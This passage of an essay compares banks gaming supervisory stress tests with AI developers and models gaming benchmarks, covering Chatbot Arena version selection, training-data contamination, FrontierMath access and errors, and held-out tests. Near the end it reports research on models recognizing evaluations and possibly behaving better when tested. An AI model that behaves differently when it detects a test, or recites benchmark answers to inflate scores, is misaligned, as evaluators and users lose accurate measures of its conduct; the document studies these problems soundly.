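The 2016 models would have produced far larger losses in the 2014 test, so they were not more lenient in general. But in each year, the banks' models produced lower total losses than the other year's models would have. The same pattern appeared at individual banks. If the new scenario and changes in a bank's loans would have raised its projected losses by 10 percent, changes to its models typically lowered them by about 8 percent. Without the model changes, projected losses in 2016 would have been higher by 2.8 percent of CET1 capital on average, and by 12 percent for the 20 banks that gained most.

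A bank might change its models for good reasons, and the banks' models predicted actual losses about as well in 2016 as in 2014, or slightly better. But changes in the share of bad loans did not explain the model changes, and honest corrections would not be expected to lower projected losses most where the new test would otherwise have raised them most. When the 2016 results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had lowered their projected losses more, but the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also rose more, so investors did not seem to think the loans had become safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs concluded that investors expected lower capital requirements and larger dividends.

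This is strong evidence that banks will use their freedom over a model to get a better result. It is weaker evidence of what they do when they can read a model but not change it. A US bank that knows the Fed's equations still has to buy or sell something to improve its result, which costs money and shows up in the data it reports.

US banks did find such trades while the models were partly secret. Results had become fairly predictable by then. Among banks that took both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated, according to research by Glasserman and Tangirala that Niepmann and Stebunovs cite. Barr said some banks began buying "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. Many were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and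 they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

The hedges would have been much less useful in a real recession. A bank would have to keep renewing them, and sellers would charge far more as a deep recession became more likely. In the test, however, the Fed applied a sudden recession to the contracts the bank already held, so the bank got credit for protection it probably could not have afforded to maintain.

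This is the clearest case of gaming in the US evidence, because the test result improved by far more than the bank's actual protection did. But Barr, who opposes full disclosure, named no banks and gave no exact amounts. His example also concerns the scenario more than the equations, since a bank could guess that the next test would feature a deep recession without knowing any of the model's coefficients. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges, which gives some support to the trade groups' argument that monitoring can catch gaming. It is harder to catch a bank that moves into ordinary loans whose risk the model underestimates, because the loans look like normal business.

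### A published test that went out of date

The best-known US example of a fully public model is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee home mortgages. Under a 1992 law, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, had to base a capital requirement on a stress test and disclose the model in full. The agency took almost a decade to build the model and published the scenarios, equations and coefficients in the Federal Register. The requirement took effect in the third quarter of 2002.

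Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) says the test was "fully disclosed" and "failed spectacularly."

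Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) investigated why in a later version, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. They concentrated on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The agency had estimated its model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Using the published coefficients, the economists calculated what the model would have predicted if the agency had known the future path of house prices and interest rates. Even with that information, the model predicted at the end of 2007 that about 0.5 percent of the mortgages would default within two years, but about 2 percent did. Over the whole crisis, defaults were roughly four to five times the forecast.

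Frame and his coauthors then re-estimated the same equations every quarter on the most recent seven years of data. This alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. One reason was that small down payments had become much riskier. In the original data, a borrower who financed more than 90 percent of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as one who financed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default in the newer data.

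They also worked out what the updated forecasts would have meant for capital. The law already set a fixed capital minimum of 0.45 percent for mortgage guarantees. Under the old model, projected losses did not exceed that minimum until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies collapsed. With regular updating, they would have exceeded it three quarters earlier. By the time of the government takeover, projected losses were 0.51 percent of the mortgages under the old model, 1.7 percent under the updated one, and about 3.7 percent under a version with more variables, such as credit scores and local unemployment.

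The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 percent from their peak in the scenario, compared with almost 18 percent in the actual crash. The scenario also had prices rising by 2 percent over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. With the actual path of prices and the fullest version of the model, projected losses would have passed the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Frame and colleagues blame the agency less for the size of the fall than for the early rise, because almost nobody expected such a large crash. The test also ignored mortgages the companies had yet to buy, and loans from 2006 and 2007 accounted for more than half of the defaults in 2008.

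All of these failures could have happened without Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac gaming the test. The stress test requirement never constrained either company, so they had little reason to rearrange their holdings to reduce the requirement. Down payments and credit scores on the mortgages they bought worsened only modestly, although the available data might miss subtler changes. The case therefore gives little support to one commenter's claim to the Fed that full disclosure had made the test useless, if the commenter meant that the companies exploited it.

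It gives more support to Barr, who cites it as an example of a model that became fixed while risks grew. Frame and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason, that the duty to publish every detail may have discouraged updates by making any material change cumbersome, though the agency did issue technical amendments to the rule in December 2006. The effect of disclosure cannot be separated from that of neglect here, because a secret model would have missed the same defaults if nobody had updated it, and the agency would have caught many of them by re-estimating its public model each quarter.

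## The same problem in evaluations of advanced AI models

Developers of AI models often know a lot about the tests that rank their products. A typical evaluation, or benchmark, measures the share of a set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Customers and investors use the scores to compare models, so a developer gains from a higher score even if the model is no better at anything else.

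Others have already looked to bank stress tests for lessons about AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge described how regulators use the tests. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies ideas from stress testing to AI agents. The part-by-part comparison below does not come from either work.

| Bank stress test | AI evaluation |
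|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Organization that runs the test |
| Scenario | Test questions |
| Supervisory model | Scoring method, such as an answer key or users' votes |
| Bank's portfolio | Trained AI model |
| Jump-off date | Date on which the developer can no longer change the model |
| Stress capital buffer | Usually no legal requirement |

The Fed published its scenarios but kept its models secret. AI evaluators who keep part of a test secret usually withhold the questions and explain how they score the answers. Unlike the Fed's scenarios, the questions often stay in use for years, and a developer who has them can train a model to recite the answers.

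### Choosing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard created in 2023, has no fixed list of questions to leak. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, while academic laboratories tested none in the period studied.

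Picking the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical models and random error typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the models' true level.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance, but a developer could have published the higher score and discarded the other. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less reliable because it reports a gain of about 100 points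 from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Companies with many models on the site also collected more of its users' requests, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

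Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few contests. Their trial with identical copies is still convincing, because the result follows from simple statistics.

A bank would have the same advantage if the Fed let it submit 27 balance sheets and published only the best result. Keeping the questions secret would not solve this problem, because a developer can pick the luckiest score without knowing the questions. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

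### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories and discussion forums. A developer can therefore train on test questions without meaning to.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four base models, which have had their initial training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the official answers, in one case reproducing the spelling mistake "examble". Over many runs, it reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval,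 a set of programming exercises, compared with 9 percent for DeepSeek's model.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

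On the adjusted scores, ERNIE falls from first place to last. These scores do not measure ability either, because a model might have been able to solve some of the questions it recited, and might have memorized others without reciting them. But they show that the original ranking could depend on which model had seen the test.

The same study tested two newer models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of those tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder.

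Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated grading rules that were not in its instructions. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. A musician might guess similar ranges from convention, so the results across tasks are better evidence. An automated judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

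In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model matched US models released about two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included two held-out tests. Developers cannot train or tune models on a held-out test because the evaluator keeps the questions from them.

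That gap does not prove gaming. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent on a public programming test and 44 percent on CAISI's unpublished one, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar drop, from 73 to 41 percent, so the unpublished test may have been harder. DeepSeek could also have reported the tests on which its model happened to do best, which would have widened the gap without any training on test questions.

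### Protecting a test, and the cost

Holding questions back is the most direct defence against memorization, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Outsiders have found mistakes in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter checks to 251 of the tasks and found that many accepted solutions did not work. The scores of the top five AI agents fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, and the agent in first place dropped to fifth. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the official solutions to three other public coding benchmarks. In one, only 11 of 140 tasks met the benchmark's original standard for validity every time.

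Publication also let models memorize SWE-bench Verified. According to an OpenAI post quoted by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task and its official solution when given only the task's identification code. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and said it was building "new, uncontaminated evaluations".

Even a held-out test can leak when an evaluator uses it. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro's files, so CAISI avoided this problem by running the model on computers that CAISI chose.

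Evaluators can also replace their questions regularly. This costs money, and it makes scores from different years harder to compare because the new questions may differ in difficulty. The banks made a similar complaint about the Fed's changing scenarios.

A stricter defence is to freeze the model before anyone writes or collects the questions, much as the Fed's new jump-off date fixes the balance sheet before banks see the draft scenario. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a programming contest that worked this way. After 616 teams had entered, the organizers closed submissions and only then began collecting the test questions. They planned to announce the first winners three months later. That delay is acceptable in a contest, but it would make a score much less useful to someone choosing between models that developers replace every few weeks.

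### What happened with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement. Epoch added, in a statement on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training.

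OpenAI therefore had an opportunity to game the test that its competitors lacked. The held-out problems made it possible to look for signs that it had done so. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported these results for GPT-5.4 Pro, with Tier 4 being the hardest group:

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
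| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the first column should be higher in both rows. It is lower in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage, particularly in Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI could see the held-out problems but not their solutions. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no obvious advantage. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

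Developers could also get a high score without privileged access to the problems. The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 percentage points on Tier 4, although OpenAI was the only developer with that access.

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42 percent. In June, about a year and a half after announcing the benchmark, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Only twelve of those are public. If the rest had been public too, mathematicians might have found many of the errors sooner.

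The one use of wrong answers in a secret key is that they can help detect models that have memorized it. A model earns the point on these problems only by giving the key's wrong answer, so an evaluator who discovers the errors can check whether any model did suspiciously well on them.

A few months after the revision, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on Tier 4. Gaming cannot explain much of that result. Epoch had held back 20 Tier 4 problems and removed only seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 held-out problems should have remained. To score 98 percent, the model must have solved nearly all of them. But a test on which a model scores 98 percent can no longer measure progress, even if its owner has kept the problems secret.

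Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), avoids the problem of a leaked answer key by using 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent. The questions and the scoring method can both be public, at least until somebody publishes a solution that later models can learn. By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, but Epoch AI (2026) noted that the published knowledge cutoffs of the models it had tested were no later than June, before any of the solutions appeared.

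### Where the comparison breaks down

AI evaluators can detect gaming much more easily than the Fed can. Only a severe recession would show whether a bank's better result reflected lower risk, but an evaluator who suspects that a model has memorized the test questions can write new ones of similar difficulty and test the model again.

Secret tests probably also discourage useful work less in AI than in banking. A bank may give up a sound loan for fear of failing the test, as in Leitner and Williams's model, but an AI developer can still sell customers a useful skill that a hidden benchmark doesn't measure.

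Unlike a loan portfolio, an AI model may recognize a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 ordinary uses and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked.

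A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass a safety evaluation even if its developer did nothing to game it. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this if the model can recognize an unfamiliar test by its style. Evidence on how much recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue a safety assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

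The tests also differ in legal force. The banks could demand notice and comment because the Fed's test set a binding capital requirement. A developer may lose customers over a poor score on FrontierMath or Chatbot Arena, but it faces no legal penalty. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it sets no pass mark comparable to a capital ratio.

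The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized the White House in August for keeping secret the criteria it used to evaluate advanced models, including the definition of a "covered model." Cato accepted that the government should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but saw no reason to hide the basic rules. Cato's objection resembles the banks' complaint about secret law. Developers would have a much stronger claim to see and comment on the criteria if a bad result could legally stop them from releasing a model.
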